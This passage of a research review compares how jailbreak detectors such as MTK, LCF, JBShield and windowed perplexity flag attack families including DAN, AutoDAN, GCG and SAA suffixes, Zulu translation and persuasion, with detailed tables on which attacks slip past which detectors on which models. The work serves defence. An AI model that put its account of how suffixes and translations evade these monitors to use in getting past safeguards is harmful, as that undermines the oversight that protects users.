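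AutoDAN on Mistral is the striking failure. MTK caught about one prompt in nine, even though its AUROC of 0.925 would look respectable in most papers. The explanation is that most AutoDAN prompts scored just below the threshold. Harmless prompts outscored AutoDAN prompts in 7.5% of pairs, so by the same reasoning as for Llama-3, the average missed prompt still scored higher than roughly 92% of harmless prompts. To be flagged, it had to score higher than about 95%. (This is approximate, since the harmless prompts behind the AUROC may not be the ones behind the threshold.)

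Zhang and colleagues used AutoDAN to illustrate how clearly MTK separates jailbreaks from harmless prompts. With a fixed threshold, MTK still separates AutoDAN prompts from harmless ones on Llama 2 and Llama 3, but not on Mistral. This may be partly because MTK's released settings for Mistral compare a new prompt's hidden states with reference states from an adjacent layer rather than the same layer. Tehabsim and colleagues kept this setting to test the detector as released. It can't be the whole explanation, because MTK caught 94% of the in-the-wild prompts on Mistral with the same setting.

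### JBShield: a comparison with labelled attacks

An operator who already has examples of jailbreaks can give them to the detector. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *JBShield*, a different team from the one behind MTK, built a detector that needs 30 harmless prompts, 30 openly harmful requests and 30 jailbreaks. It works as follows:

1. It pairs the harmful requests with harmless prompts at random, subtracts the hidden states in each pair, and finds the main direction in which they differ. This direction represents harmful content.
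2. It does the same with jailbreaks and openly harmful requests. The resulting direction represents whatever makes the model comply.
3. For a new prompt, it computes the difference from the average harmless prompt and the difference from the average harmful request, and measures how closely each one lines up with the corresponding direction.
4. It flags the prompt if both similarities exceed their thresholds.

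Each comparison uses the layer where the two groups of prompts differ most. JBShield flags a prompt only if its hidden state differs in two particular directions, whereas LCF can flag a prompt just for being unusual.

Researchers can also translate the directions into words by finding the tokens in the model's vocabulary that match them best. For AutoDAN on Mistral, the words for the second direction included "character" and "persona", which supports treating AutoDAN as a form of role-play. For the in-the-wild prompts, they included "understood" and "received".

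Zhang, Zhai and colleagues report "accuracy" and F1 instead of detection and false-positive rates. Their accuracy seems to be a detection rate, however. They tested equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, so a detector that flagged nothing would normally be 50% accurate, but their results include several detectors with an accuracy of 0%. If t is the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then with equal numbers of both kinds of prompt:

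F1 = 2t / (1 + t + f), so f = 2t/F1 − 1 − t

For the in-the-wild prompts on Mistral, t is 0.84 and F1 is 0.86, which gives a false-positive rate of about 11%. The table shows the results of this formula for every model. Rounding in the published figures makes these rates uncertain by about two percentage points.

| Model | In-the-wild flagged | Harmless flagged | AutoDAN flagged | Harmless flagged |
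|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 84% | 11% | 97% | 3% |
| Vicuna-7B | 82% | 16% | 97% | 3% |
| Vicuna-13B | 99% | 3% | 99% | 1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 84% | 11% | 98% | 2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 91% | 7% | 97% | 3% |

The false-positive rates differ between the two attacks because JBShield gets a separate calibration for each one.

Labelled attacks gave no obvious advantage on in-the-wild prompts. On Llama 2, JBShield caught fewer of them than MTK did and flagged more harmless prompts, though the two studies drew different samples. On Mistral, JBShield's detection rate for in-the-wild prompts fell from 90% with 10 examples of each kind to 81% with 50. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, which is strange because more data usually reduces overfitting. In-the-wild jailbreaks come from many writers with different ideas, so a single average direction may not suit all of them.

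JBShield did much better on AutoDAN, catching 97% of these prompts on Mistral compared with MTK's 11%. It doesn't seem to need examples of AutoDAN, since it still caught over 90% on Mistral when its 30 example jailbreaks came from any of the other families. Mistral's hidden states therefore contain enough information to recognise AutoDAN, and MTK misses these prompts because of how it summarises that information and where its threshold lies.

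Two simpler methods serve as baselines for the in-the-wild prompts. A perplexity filter caught 1% of them on every model, which confirms that they read as ordinary prose. Llama Guard, a language model fine-tuned to recognise harmful content, caught 41% to 68%.

### Why an average would be misleading

All three detectors have results on Llama-3-8B, so it is the best model for comparing them.

| Detector | Attack prompts | Attacks flagged | Source of harmless prompts | Harmless flagged |
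|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCF | DAN templates | 92% | instruction examples | 13% |
| LCF | softer role-play | 62% | instruction examples | 13% |
| MTK | in-the-wild | 93.8% | real users | 3.2% |
| MTK | AutoDAN | 95.6% | real users | 3.2% |
| JBShield | in-the-wild | 91% | instruction examples | about 7% |
| JBShield | AutoDAN | 97% | instruction examples | about 3% |

The detection rates look similar except on softer role-play, but they come from thresholds with very different false-positive rates. LCF would catch fewer DAN prompts at MTK's 3.2% false-positive rate, though we can't work out how many fewer from its AUROC. The harmless prompts also differ. Real users write odder prompts than people who compose instruction examples, so a given false-positive rate is harder to achieve on real traffic.

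An average would also depend on the mix of attacks, and nobody knows the real-world mix. LCF on Llama-3 would catch 77% of a set that was half DAN prompts and half softer role-play, but 89% of a set with nine DAN prompts for every softer one.

The choice of model matters at least as much. MTK's detection rate for AutoDAN ranges from 11% to 96% across four models, so the average of 69% describes none of them well. All the models in these tests date from 2023 or 2024 and have at most 14 billion parameters. Min and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

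No anomaly score in the tests above had error rates nearly as low as those of the classifier that Piet and colleagues retrained every week, though the data were different. The reason to use anomaly scores on DAN-style prompts is therefore that they don't need labelled attacks.

### Flagging a prompt is not the same as preventing harm

Many of the prompts that count towards a detection rate would have failed anyway. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues tried 50 in-the-wild prompts on each model without any defence, and 24% of them produced an unsafe answer on Llama 3, 38% on Vicuna-7B and 56% on Mistral.

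In the MTK paper, Zhang and colleagues estimate how often an attack both works and escapes detection by multiplying its success rate by the detector's miss rate. With MTK's miss rates, this gives about 1.5% for in-the-wild prompts on Llama 3 (0.24 × 0.062) and 10% on Vicuna-7B (0.38 × 0.275). MTK's worst result on role-play is for AutoDAN on Mistral, where it misses 89% of prompts. All 50 of the AutoDAN prompts that Zhang, Zhai and colleagues tried there succeeded, so the estimate is also 89%.

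The multiplication is only correct if successful prompts are as easy to detect as unsuccessful ones. On Vicuna-7B, the true figure could be from 0%, if all the prompts that MTK misses would have failed anyway, to 27.5%, if they would all have worked. JBShield's results offer some evidence on this. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues collected 100 in-the-wild prompts that had succeeded against all five models, used 30 for calibration and tested JBShield on the other 70. JBShield detected more of these than of ordinary in-the-wild prompts on Mistral (88% against 84%) and Vicuna-7B (87% against 82%), the same share on Llama 2 (84%), and fewer on Llama 3 (86% against 91%) and Vicuna-13B (79% against 99%). These results show no consistent sign that successful prompts are harder to detect, although the drop on Vicuna-13B is large even for a sample of 70.

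Whether a jailbreak succeeds also depends on what the defence does after flagging the prompt. LCF returns a fixed safe message, which prevents any harmful answer. JBShield can instead alter the model's hidden states, strengthening the direction for harmful content and weakening the one for compliance, so that the model generates its own refusal. This cut the success rate of in-the-wild prompts from 24% to 0% on Llama 3, but only from 56% to 24% on Mistral. JBShield had missed only 16% of these prompts on Mistral, so some of the flagged ones probably still got a harmful answer.

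The success rates are probably too high because automated judges are unreliable. Tehabsim and colleagues hand-checked 40 answers that the HarmBench judge had labelled harmful, and only 3 contained harmful information that someone could act on. They therefore treat their detection rates only as the share of attack prompts flagged, and make no claim about how much harm MTK would prevent.

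## Why are other jailbreak families caught at different rates?

Attacks that use the same technique can have very different detection rates. GCG and SAA both add an optimised suffix to a harmful request, but MTK flags 95% of GCG prompts and only one SAA prompt in 500 on Llama 3. On Mistral, it flags every SAA prompt. Much of this variation comes from what each score measures and how each model represents the prompt. Which layers an attack disturbs seems to matter less.

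### Detection rates by family

Min and colleagues ran LCF on 200 GCG prompts, with the same calibration as for DAN. It flagged 65.5% of them on Llama-3-8B, 84.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, and 99% on both Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B. The 95% interval for Llama-3 is 59% to 72%, so LCF clearly catches GCG less often than DAN on that model. The prompts came from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and Min and colleagues don't report optimising the suffixes for the models they tested. A suffix tuned to one model may have no effect on another, so some of the flagged prompts may not have been working attacks.

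MTK has results for many more families, taken from the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues that set thresholds on real users' prompts. The table leaves out the in-the-wild and AutoDAN sets. The persuasion row combines three small sets, with 100 prompts in all.

| Family | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix (SAA) | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 42.9% | 95.2% | 87.6% | 92.2% |
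| Translation into Zulu | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
| Request decomposition (DrAttack) | 58.4% | 86.2% | 12.4% | 78.8% |
| Persuasion | 53% | 60% | 45% | 41% |
| Attacker-refined (PAIR) | 76.8% | 82.8% | 90.6% | 72.6% |
| Attacker-refined (TAP) | 80% | 92% | 82% | 82% |
| JailJudge benchmark prompts | 54.8% | 87.6% | 55.0% | 51.2% |
| Harmless prompts | 5.4% | 3.2% | 4.8% | 4.2% |

Detection rates are steadiest for prompts refined by an attacking model, at between 73% and 92%, and vary most for SAA and Zulu. Which model is easier to protect depends on the jailbreak family. On Llama 3, MTK catches AutoDAN most often and SAA least often, while on Mistral it catches SAA most often and AutoDAN least often.

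Some of these figures are less reliable than they look. The GCG rate on Llama 2 comes from only 42 prompts, which gives an interval of 29% to 58%. The 100% rate for SAA on Mistral depends on the random seed that selects MTK's reference bank and other parts of the test. The median over 50 seeds was 30%.

Detection rates for persuasion prompts also depend on which model wrote them. MTK flagged 48% to 73% of the prompts written by GPT-4, but only 24% to 41% of those written by Llama 2. Llama 2 may have toned down the harmful requests while rewriting them, in which case missing them would matter less. Tehabsim and colleagues did not test whether it did.

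### Whether families disturb different layers

Detection rates may differ because each family affects a different part of the model. When Min and colleagues split LCF's score by layer, the largest deviations were in layers 0 to 5 for GCG and DAN, layers 3 to 12 for softer role-play, and layers 12 to 23 for harmful requests without a jailbreak. They suggest that gibberish and stock DAN phrases disrupt the model's initial processing of the tokens, while the middle layers deal more with meaning.

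Min and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. The layer ranges are also hard to compare, because the models have between 28 and 48 layers. Layer 12 is nearly halfway through Qwen2.5-7B but only a quarter of the way through Qwen2.5-14B.

Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't predict the detection rates. DAN and GCG cause their largest deviations in the same layers, yet on Llama-3 LCF flags 92% of DAN prompts and 65.5% of GCG prompts. Softer role-play acts deeper in the model than GCG, but LCF flags about as much of it on Llama-3 (62%) and more of it on Qwen2.5-7B (100% compared with 84.5%). This is to be expected, because LCF puts all the layers on a common scale before combining them, which gives early layers no built-in advantage.

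How a deviation is spread across layers could matter more than its depth. Suppose two layers have a correlation of 0.6, as in the earlier example. Layer scores of 3 and 0 give an overall score of 3.75. Scores of 2.12 and 2.12 are the same straight-line distance from zero but give only 2.37, because the two layers often rise together in harmless prompts. So an attack with a sharp effect at one layer can score higher than one with a broad effect. Min and colleagues list dispersed signals as a weakness of LCF, although their examples are backdoors. They don't report how widely GCG's effect is spread across Llama-3's layers.

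The results for MTK seem to conflict with the idea that the signs of a jailbreak are confined to the first six layers. Zhang and colleagues tested MTK on Llama 2 and Llama 3 using only layers 0 to 15, only layers 16 to 31, and all layers. The deeper half consistently beat the shallower half, and using every layer worked best.

Both findings can be correct, because LCF measures the change at each layer while MTK compares the hidden states themselves. Each layer builds on the hidden state from the layer before, so a large change at layer 3 can still affect which reference prompts are nearest at layer 25.

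Zhang and colleagues don't have a settled account of depth either. In one passage, they describe jailbreaks as closest to harmful requests around layers 16 to 20, then moving towards harmless prompts after about layer 22. In another, they write that harmful features tend to dominate in the shallow layers. They use all the layers because, they stress, the most informative ones differ between models and even between prompts.

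### Different scores measure different kinds of oddness

A stronger explanation is that a prompt can be unusual in one respect and ordinary in another. The clearest example is perplexity, which is usually averaged over the whole prompt, so a long fluent passage can mask a short string of gibberish. Windowed perplexity avoids this by scoring short stretches separately.

For example, suppose a prompt has 180 tokens of fluent text, with an average negative log-probability of 3, and a 20-token suffix with an average of 9. The average for the whole prompt is 3.6, which gives a perplexity of about 37, not far above the 20 of the fluent text alone. A window that covers only the suffix has a perplexity of about 8,100.

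Tehabsim and colleagues compared windowed perplexity with MTK, the gradient-based GradSafe and two other detectors that use a model's internals:

- HiddenDetect measures how closely the hidden states align with a direction that represents refusal.
- The linear probe is a simple classifier that they trained on the hidden states of MTK's reference bank.

The table gives the share of SAA prompts each one flagged, with thresholds set for about 5% false positives.

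| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| GradSafe | 81.2% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| HiddenDetect | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.2% | 0% | 46.6% | 0% |
| Windowed perplexity | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25.2% |

On Llama 3, all four internal detectors miss nearly every SAA prompt, while a detector that doesn't use the model's internal state catches them all. SAA prompts therefore differ from ordinary prompts in at least one respect. The results don't rank the detectors fairly, because Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt HiddenDetect, and also had to adapt GradSafe on every model except Llama 2.

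Windowed perplexity does much worse on the other eleven attack sets, most of which are fluent text. Its detection rate on them averages 18% for Llama 2, 16% for Llama 3, 14% for Mistral and 11% for Vicuna. Some of those detections probably come from GCG, whose suffixes are also gibberish, so the rates on fluent attacks are likely even lower.

Oddly, windowed perplexity flags exactly 25.2% of the SAA prompts for Vicuna whether the threshold is set for 5% false positives or 1%. This suggests that about a quarter of them contain extremely improbable text and the rest contain nothing unusual enough to flag. Tehabsim and colleagues don't explain why Vicuna differs from the other models.

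An operator could combine MTK with windowed perplexity and flag a prompt if either score exceeds its threshold. At its stricter setting, windowed perplexity still catches every SAA prompt on the two Llama models and flags only 0.6% of harmless prompts on Llama 2 and 1.0% on Llama 3. Adding it to MTK would raise the average detection rate across the twelve sets from 57% to at least 64% on Llama 2, and from 74% to at least 82% on Llama 3. It would add at most one false positive per 100 harmless prompts. On Vicuna, the gain from SAA would be much smaller.

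MTK is more useful on fluent prompts that still contain a recognisable harmful request. That may be why its detection rates for PAIR and TAP are fairly high on all four models. Persuasive prompts often present the request itself as something more acceptable, which could explain why MTK catches fewer of them.

LCF also misses some of the available information, as MTK did with AutoDAN on Mistral. On GCG attacks against Llama-3, LCF had an AUROC of 0.864, while LLMScan, which learns from labelled attacks, had 1.000.

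### Why a suffix makes SAA prompts look harmless to MTK

The SAA misses follow from the way MTK turns distances into ranks. Tehabsim and colleagues write a prompt's average rank at each layer as:

r = (k + 1)/2 + (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ)/k

Here k is the number of harmless references, normally ten, and mⱼ is the number of harmful references closer to the prompt than the j-th nearest harmless one. The first term is always 5.5 when k is ten, so only the second term varies between prompts. The second term is the average of mⱼ over the k harmless references.

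Harmless prompts don't always have the minimum r of 5.5. For example, r is 7.5 if an average of two harmful references come before each of the ten harmless ones.

Tehabsim and colleagues reconstructed these ranks for SAA and found that SAA prompts had fewer harmful references ahead than harmless prompts did on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Vicuna, so the attacks looked more harmless than real harmless prompts by MTK's measure. On Mistral, SAA prompts had more harmful references ahead than harmless prompts did, which fits MTK's high detection rate there.

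MTK's Isolation Forest can treat unusually low ranks, like unusually high ones, as signs of an outlier. This probably explains why SAA still has an AUROC of 0.942 on Llama 2 and 0.918 on Llama 3. But low ranks are common among harmless prompts, so a sequence of them is hard to isolate. Most SAA prompts score fairly high but still below the threshold.

The original SAA test was limited because its 500 prompts share one underlying request and differ mainly in their suffixes. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built a second set, SAA-850, with 850 different harmful requests. Each prompt uses one of the original templates and suffixes. They then tested the same requests without the suffix.

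| SAA-850 prompts flagged by MTK | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With suffix | 11.2% | 0.7% | 99.9% | 1.8% |
| Suffix removed | 93.5% | 96.9% | 99.5% | 6.7% |

On the two Llama models, the suffix clearly accounts for most of the misses. Removing it raises detection from 11.2% to 93.5% on Llama 2 and from almost 0% to 97% on Llama 3. The low rates in the first test were therefore not due to the single request it used.

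A likely reason is that MTK uses only the last token's hidden state, from which the model chooses the first word of its answer. Attackers optimise these suffixes to make the model begin by agreeing. If a suffix succeeds, that hidden state should resemble the ones that precede helpful answers, most of which are responses to harmless prompts. SAA-850 pairs its suffixes with new requests without optimising them again, so any effect they have on the hidden state doesn't depend on a close match between suffix and request.

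HiddenDetect offers some support for this on Llama 3. Its AUROC for SAA is 0.090, so harmless prompts had the higher score in 91% of pairs. Since the score measures closeness to refusal, SAA prompts seem to leave Llama 3 even further from refusing than ordinary questions do. The pattern reverses on Llama 2, where the AUROC is 0.765, so the explanation may differ between the models.

The suffix can't explain the results on Vicuna, because MTK misses 93% of SAA prompts there even when the suffix is removed. MTK doesn't generally fail to recognise harmful requests on that model either, since it catches 92% of GCG prompts. The remaining difference is SAA's fixed template, which may be enough on its own to make the prompts look harmless to MTK.

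### The same prompt in different models

The Zulu results are the best evidence that models represent the same attack differently. MTK flags 3.4% of Zulu prompts on Llama 2 and 75.2% on Llama 3, even though a translation doesn't depend on the model that receives it. PAIR prompts and optimised suffixes are weaker evidence because they may be tailored to their target model.

The two models with low rates are Vicuna and Llama 2 (10.8% and 3.4%), and Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. If Llama 2 learnt little Zulu, its hidden states may contain little information about what a Zulu request means. The prompt would then be about equally close to the harmful and harmless references, so it would look slightly unusual but not especially harmful. A model that understands more of the request could place it nearer to the harmful references. This explanation is a guess, because Tehabsim and colleagues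 did not test how well each model reads Zulu.

SelfDefend is a helpful comparison because it has a separate language model judge the prompt and doesn't use the target's hidden states. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, its AUROC was 0.876 for Zulu on all four models and between 0.946 and 0.948 for SAA. Its AUROC for PAIR varied more, from 0.789 to 0.913, as one would expect if PAIR had rewritten the prompts differently for each target.

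Detectors that use the target's hidden states were far less consistent. HSF, a small classifier that uses the final-layer hidden states of the last few tokens, had an AUROC for SAA of 0.976 on Vicuna and 0.002 on Llama 3. An AUROC of 0.002 means that HSF almost always rated SAA prompts as less likely to be jailbreaks than harmless prompts. Llama 3's hidden states clearly distinguished the two, but HSF had learnt to associate the difference with harmless prompts.

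Tehabsim and colleagues report 48 detection rates for MTK, covering twelve attack sets on four models. A standard analysis of variance attributes 43% of the variation to differences in average rate between attack sets and 6% to differences in average rate between models. The other 51% comes from particular combinations of attack and model, such as SAA on Mistral. The 100% rate for that combination came from an unusually favourable seed, and replacing it with the median SAA rate lowers the 51% share to 35%.

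An operator therefore can't safely assume that a detection rate measured on one model will hold on another. Even the average for the same model can be misleading. MTK works well on Llama 3 overall, with the highest average of the four, but it misses almost every SAA prompt.

Other detectors also miss many translated prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues looked for jailbreak families of at least 50 prompts that had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a detection rate below 20%. They found at least one such family for 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model. Excluding SAA reduced this to nine combinations, and Zulu was one of the families in eight of them.

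### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

It is unclear which of the two failures of safety training makes attacks easier to detect. Attacks based on mismatched generalisation use kinds of text that safety training rarely covered, so they might get higher anomaly scores. But they could also be harder to detect, because a score such as MTK's has less signal to measure if the model doesn't recognise the harm in a translated request.

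Comparing Zulu prompts (mismatched generalisation) with persuasion prompts (mainly competing objectives) is a reasonable test of the two predictions. MTK flags a larger share of Zulu prompts than persuasion prompts on Llama 3 (75% against 60%) and Mistral (69% against 45%). It flags a far smaller share of them on Llama 2 (3% against 53%) and Vicuna (11% against 41%), so neither prediction holds on all four models.

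Attacks of the same type aren't detected at similar rates either. AutoDAN and persuasion both seem to rely mainly on competing objectives, but MTK flags 94% of AutoDAN prompts on Llama 2 and 53% of persuasive ones. On Mistral the order reverses, with 11% for AutoDAN and 45% for persuasion. Optimised suffixes and request decomposition are hard to assign to one type, and their detection rates also vary widely.

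Zhang and colleagues use the same distinction in a table of which attacks each earlier detector can handle, but their own measurements don't always match it. The table lists HSF as handling mismatched generalisation, but its AUROC on the Zulu translation attack was only 0.448 on Llama 2 and 0.216 on Llama 3. HiddenDetect isn't listed as handling it, yet reached 0.921 on Llama 2 and 0.943 on Vicuna. These results are some evidence against the table's classification, though one translation attack can't settle how a detector handles the whole category.

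The distinction probably fails because a detector relies on different data from the model's safety training, so it has its own gaps. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DecipherGuard*, studied such a gap in Llama Guard, the text classifier from the JBShield comparison. They applied ten jailbreaks to 1,879 harmful requests, and Llama Guard blocked 57.7% of the resulting prompts. Three of the jailbreaks disguised the request with a Zulu translation, Base64 encoding (a standard way of writing data as text) or a simple cipher.

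Llama Guard was trained mainly on English examples, so Yang and colleagues added a step that detects these disguises and turns the prompt back into English. The overall detection rate rose by 18.6 percentage points. If the step had no effect on the other seven jailbreaks, detection of the three disguised ones must have risen by about 62 points on average. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama Guard on jailbreak prompts without restoring the English, which raised the overall rate to 91.7%. Using both methods raised it to 92.1%.

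## Does the score respond to the attack or to unfamiliar text?

A DAN prompt differs from the calibration prompts in several ways. It contains a harmful request, tells the model to play a character, and is long and oddly written. An anomaly score combines these differences into one number, so you can't tell from a high score which difference caused it.

Four groups of prompts would help to separate the causes:

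| | No role-play | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | ordinary prompts | harmless role-play |
| Harmful request | plain harmful requests | DAN prompts |

A detector that responds to harmful content would flag both groups in the lower row, and one that responds to role-play would flag both groups in the right column. A detector that responds only when harmful content and role-play occur together would flag just the DAN prompts. If a detector flags everything except the ordinary prompts, it may be reacting to anything missing from its calibration set.

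Results for three of the groups suggest that LCF responds mostly to the DAN wrapper (the text around the request) on Llama-3 and mostly to the request itself on Qwen2.5-14B. There are no LCF results for the remaining group, harmless role-play, so we can't tell how much of either response is specific to attacks.

### Plain harmful requests

As a control, Min and colleagues ran LCF on 100 harmful requests with no jailbreak around them. The last two columns show how many percentage points the detection rate rises when the request becomes harmful, and how many more it rises when the DAN wrapper is added.

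| Model | Ordinary prompts flagged | Plain harmful requests flagged | DAN flagged | Added by harmful request | Added by DAN wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 13% | 27% | 92% | 14 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.5% | 65% | 100% | 48.5 | 35 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17% | 61% | 100% | 44 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 22% | 92% | 100% | 70 | 8 |

On Llama-3, LCF barely distinguishes a plain harmful request from a harmless prompt. The AUROC is 0.647, and the 95% interval for the detection rate is 19% to 36%. This is less of a problem because Llama-3 refuses most such requests on its own.

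On Llama-3, softer role-play raises the rate by 35 points over plain harmful requests, which is less than DAN does. The increase is also 35 points on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 33 on Gemma-2 and 8 on Qwen2.5-14B.

The 8-point figure understates the DAN wrapper's effect on Qwen2.5-14B, since a detection rate of 92% can't rise by more than 8 points. AUROC gives a better idea of the effect. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, their averages differ by √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) standard deviations, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

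On Qwen2.5-14B, this puts plain harmful requests 2.2 standard deviations above harmless prompts and DAN prompts 3.2 above them, so the wrapper adds about 1.0. On Llama-3 the figures are 0.5 and 2.1, so the wrapper adds about 1.5. The numbers are rough because the real scores won't follow the curve exactly, but they suggest that the wrapper has a substantial effect on both models. The models differ much more in how strongly LCF responds to the harmful request itself.

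Min and colleagues suggest that larger models represent harmful content more distinctly. The two Qwen models fit this, since LCF flags 65% of plain harmful requests on the smaller one and 92% on the larger, but one pair of models is weak evidence for a trend. Model family also matters, because LCF flags more than twice as many harmful requests on Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest of the four models, as on Llama-3-8B.

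### The missing group: harmless role-play

Min and colleagues did not test harmless role-play, so the existing results don't show whether the DAN wrapper raises the flag rate by itself or only when combined with a harmful request. On Llama-3, if the wrapper added 65 percentage points regardless of the request, LCF would flag about 78% of DAN prompts with a harmless request. If the wrapper raised the rate only when combined with a harmful request, LCF would flag about 13% of them, the same as for ordinary prompts.

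There are two kinds of harmless role-play to test. One is a DAN template with an innocent question at the end, such as a request for a bread recipe. Few people would send this for a good reason, so flagging it does little harm. The other is ordinary role-play, where a user asks the model to play a character in a story or an interviewer in a practice job interview. Shen and colleagues found that most in-the-wild jailbreaks are close in meaning to prompts like these, so false positives here would affect legitimate users.

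Min and colleagues' prompt-injection tests offer some indirect evidence. Each test used an email or programming question containing either malicious code or a harmless instruction to do a different task, such as answering in a simple cipher. LCF flagged all the harmless instructions on all four models. It also flagged all the malicious code in emails, where code looks out of place, but in programming questions it flagged only 43% on Llama-3, 88% on Qwen2.5-7B, 91% on Gemma-2 and 100% on Qwen2.5-14B.

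LCF can therefore give a high score to text with no harmful content, and a low score to harmful text that fits its surroundings. Flagging the planted instructions was still correct, since a prompt injection is an attack even when the requested action is harmless. But DAN wrappers contain similar commands to disregard earlier instructions, so I expect LCF to flag many of them even with an innocent question attached. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary role-play, which doesn't usually include such commands.

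DAN prompts tend to be long, sometimes hundreds of words longer than a typical instruction, so their length could also raise the score. In the injection tests, Min and colleagues compared the length of the text each planted instruction added with the rise in the score. The correlation was negative for every combination of model and task, from −0.17 to −0.67, so longer additions did not produce larger increases. They did not repeat this check for DAN prompts.

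MTK's low false-positive rates on real users' prompts, 3% to 5% in the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, don't settle the question either. If 2% of those prompts were role-play and MTK flagged every one, they would account for only two percentage points of the overall rate. Readers would need a separate false-positive rate for role-play to notice the problem.

### What the comparison with LLMScan shows

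Min and colleagues use LLMScan, the detector that trains on labelled attacks, to argue that models register harmful content even where LCF doesn't detect it. LLMScan has a small lead over LCF on DAN and a much larger one on plain harmful requests.

| Model | LLMScan's AUROC lead on DAN | LCF AUROC, plain harmful requests | LLMScan AUROC, plain harmful requests | LLMScan's lead, plain harmful requests |
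|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.073 | 0.647 | 0.986 | 0.339 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.045 | 0.805 | 0.988 | 0.183 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 | 0.842 | 0.999 | 0.157 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.012 | 0.937 | 0.981 | 0.044 |

Llama-3 evidently processes these harmful requests differently from the harmless prompts, but LCF's measurements may not capture the difference. LLMScan disturbs the model and measures the effect on its first output token and its attention, whereas LCF uses only an undisturbed pass. A better formula for combining LCF's measurements therefore might not close the gap.

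It is also unclear what LLMScan learnt. Min and colleagues describe splitting the prompts into training and test sets with equal proportions of attacks and clean prompts, but do not mention keeping each template to one set. If copies of the same template appeared in both sets, the classifier could score perfectly by recognising familiar wording. Training on some DAN templates and testing on others would show whether it had learnt anything more general.

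Plain harmful requests have no jailbreak template, so memorising templates cannot explain LLMScan's high AUROCs on them. LLMScan may have learnt to recognise harm, but it may also have learnt to recognise the style of each prompt's source. The harmful requests seem to come from JailbreakBench and the harmless prompts from a set of instruction examples, and these sources can differ in length, subject and phrasing. LCF's results have the same problem, since some of the 14 points that harmful requests add on Llama-3 could come from the change of source.

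### Two harmless collections can look different

JailbreakBench includes a harmless counterpart for each harmful request, so researchers can measure the effect of the source separately. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) did this in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* for two linear probes on Vicuna-7B, one on an early layer and one on a middle layer. They trained both probes on harmful and harmless prompts and set each threshold to flag about 1% of a collection of general instructions.

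| Measurement | Early layer | Middle layer |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, harmful requests against harmless counterparts | 0.643 | 0.933 |
| AUROC, one harmless collection against another | 0.866 | 0.792 |
| General instructions flagged | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Harmless counterparts flagged | 7% | 26% |
| Harmful requests flagged | 21% | 89% |

The early-layer probe was better at telling two harmless collections apart than at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that it is largely a topic detector, even though they trained it to detect harm. This is a reason to be cautious about LCF, because its largest deviations for DAN are also in early layers.

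The middle-layer probe detects harm, with an AUROC of 0.933 on closely matched requests, but its detection rate also depends heavily on the source of the prompts. The share it flags is 24 points higher for the harmless counterparts than for general instructions, and another 63 points higher for the harmful requests. If Min and colleagues had reported only general instructions and harmful requests, as they did for LCF, the whole 87-point difference would have looked like a response to harm.

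Anomaly scores are probably more vulnerable to this problem than probes. A probe's training data at least indicates which differences go with harm, while a detector trained only on harmless examples treats every departure from them as suspicious. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested one such detector, JailDAM, for models that accept images as well as text. It learns to reconstruct harmless inputs and flags those it reconstructs poorly. It uses general-purpose representations from a separate model, not the hidden states of the model it protects.

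In the original test, where the new harmless inputs came from the same dataset as the training examples, JailDAM had an AUROC of 0.913. When the researchers added harmless inputs from datasets it hadn't seen, including questions about medical images, the AUROC fell to 0.706. JailDAM still caught 95% of the attacks, but the share of flagged inputs that were attacks dropped from 95% to 57%. Part of that drop could come from having more harmless inputs in the test, but a larger share of harmless inputs doesn't by itself lower AUROC, so JailDAM did confuse unfamiliar inputs with attacks.

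The same paper also describes a basic detector built from the middle-layer hidden states of LLaVA, an open image-and-text model. Like LCF, the detector uses a form of Mahalanobis distance and learns only from harmless examples, in this case 414. It reached an AUROC of 0.994 on the easier test. The paper takes this as a sign that one harmless dataset is too narrow a test, which is a fair criticism of LCF's jailbreak results too. Min and colleagues themselves report that a calibration set of general instructions doesn't carry over to emails or programming questions.

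### Comparing the distance to harmless and malicious examples

The paper's proposed solution is to measure two distances and subtract one from the other:

score = distance to the nearest harmless group − distance to the nearest malicious group

Suppose a harmless medical question is 9 units from the nearest harmless group and 10 from the nearest malicious one, while the same distances for a jailbreak are 8 and 3. A plain anomaly score uses only the first distance, so it ranks the medical question as more suspicious. The contrastive score subtracts the second distance from the first, which gives −1 for the medical question and 5 for the jailbreak. Unfamiliar text therefore scores low if it is about equally far from both kinds of group.

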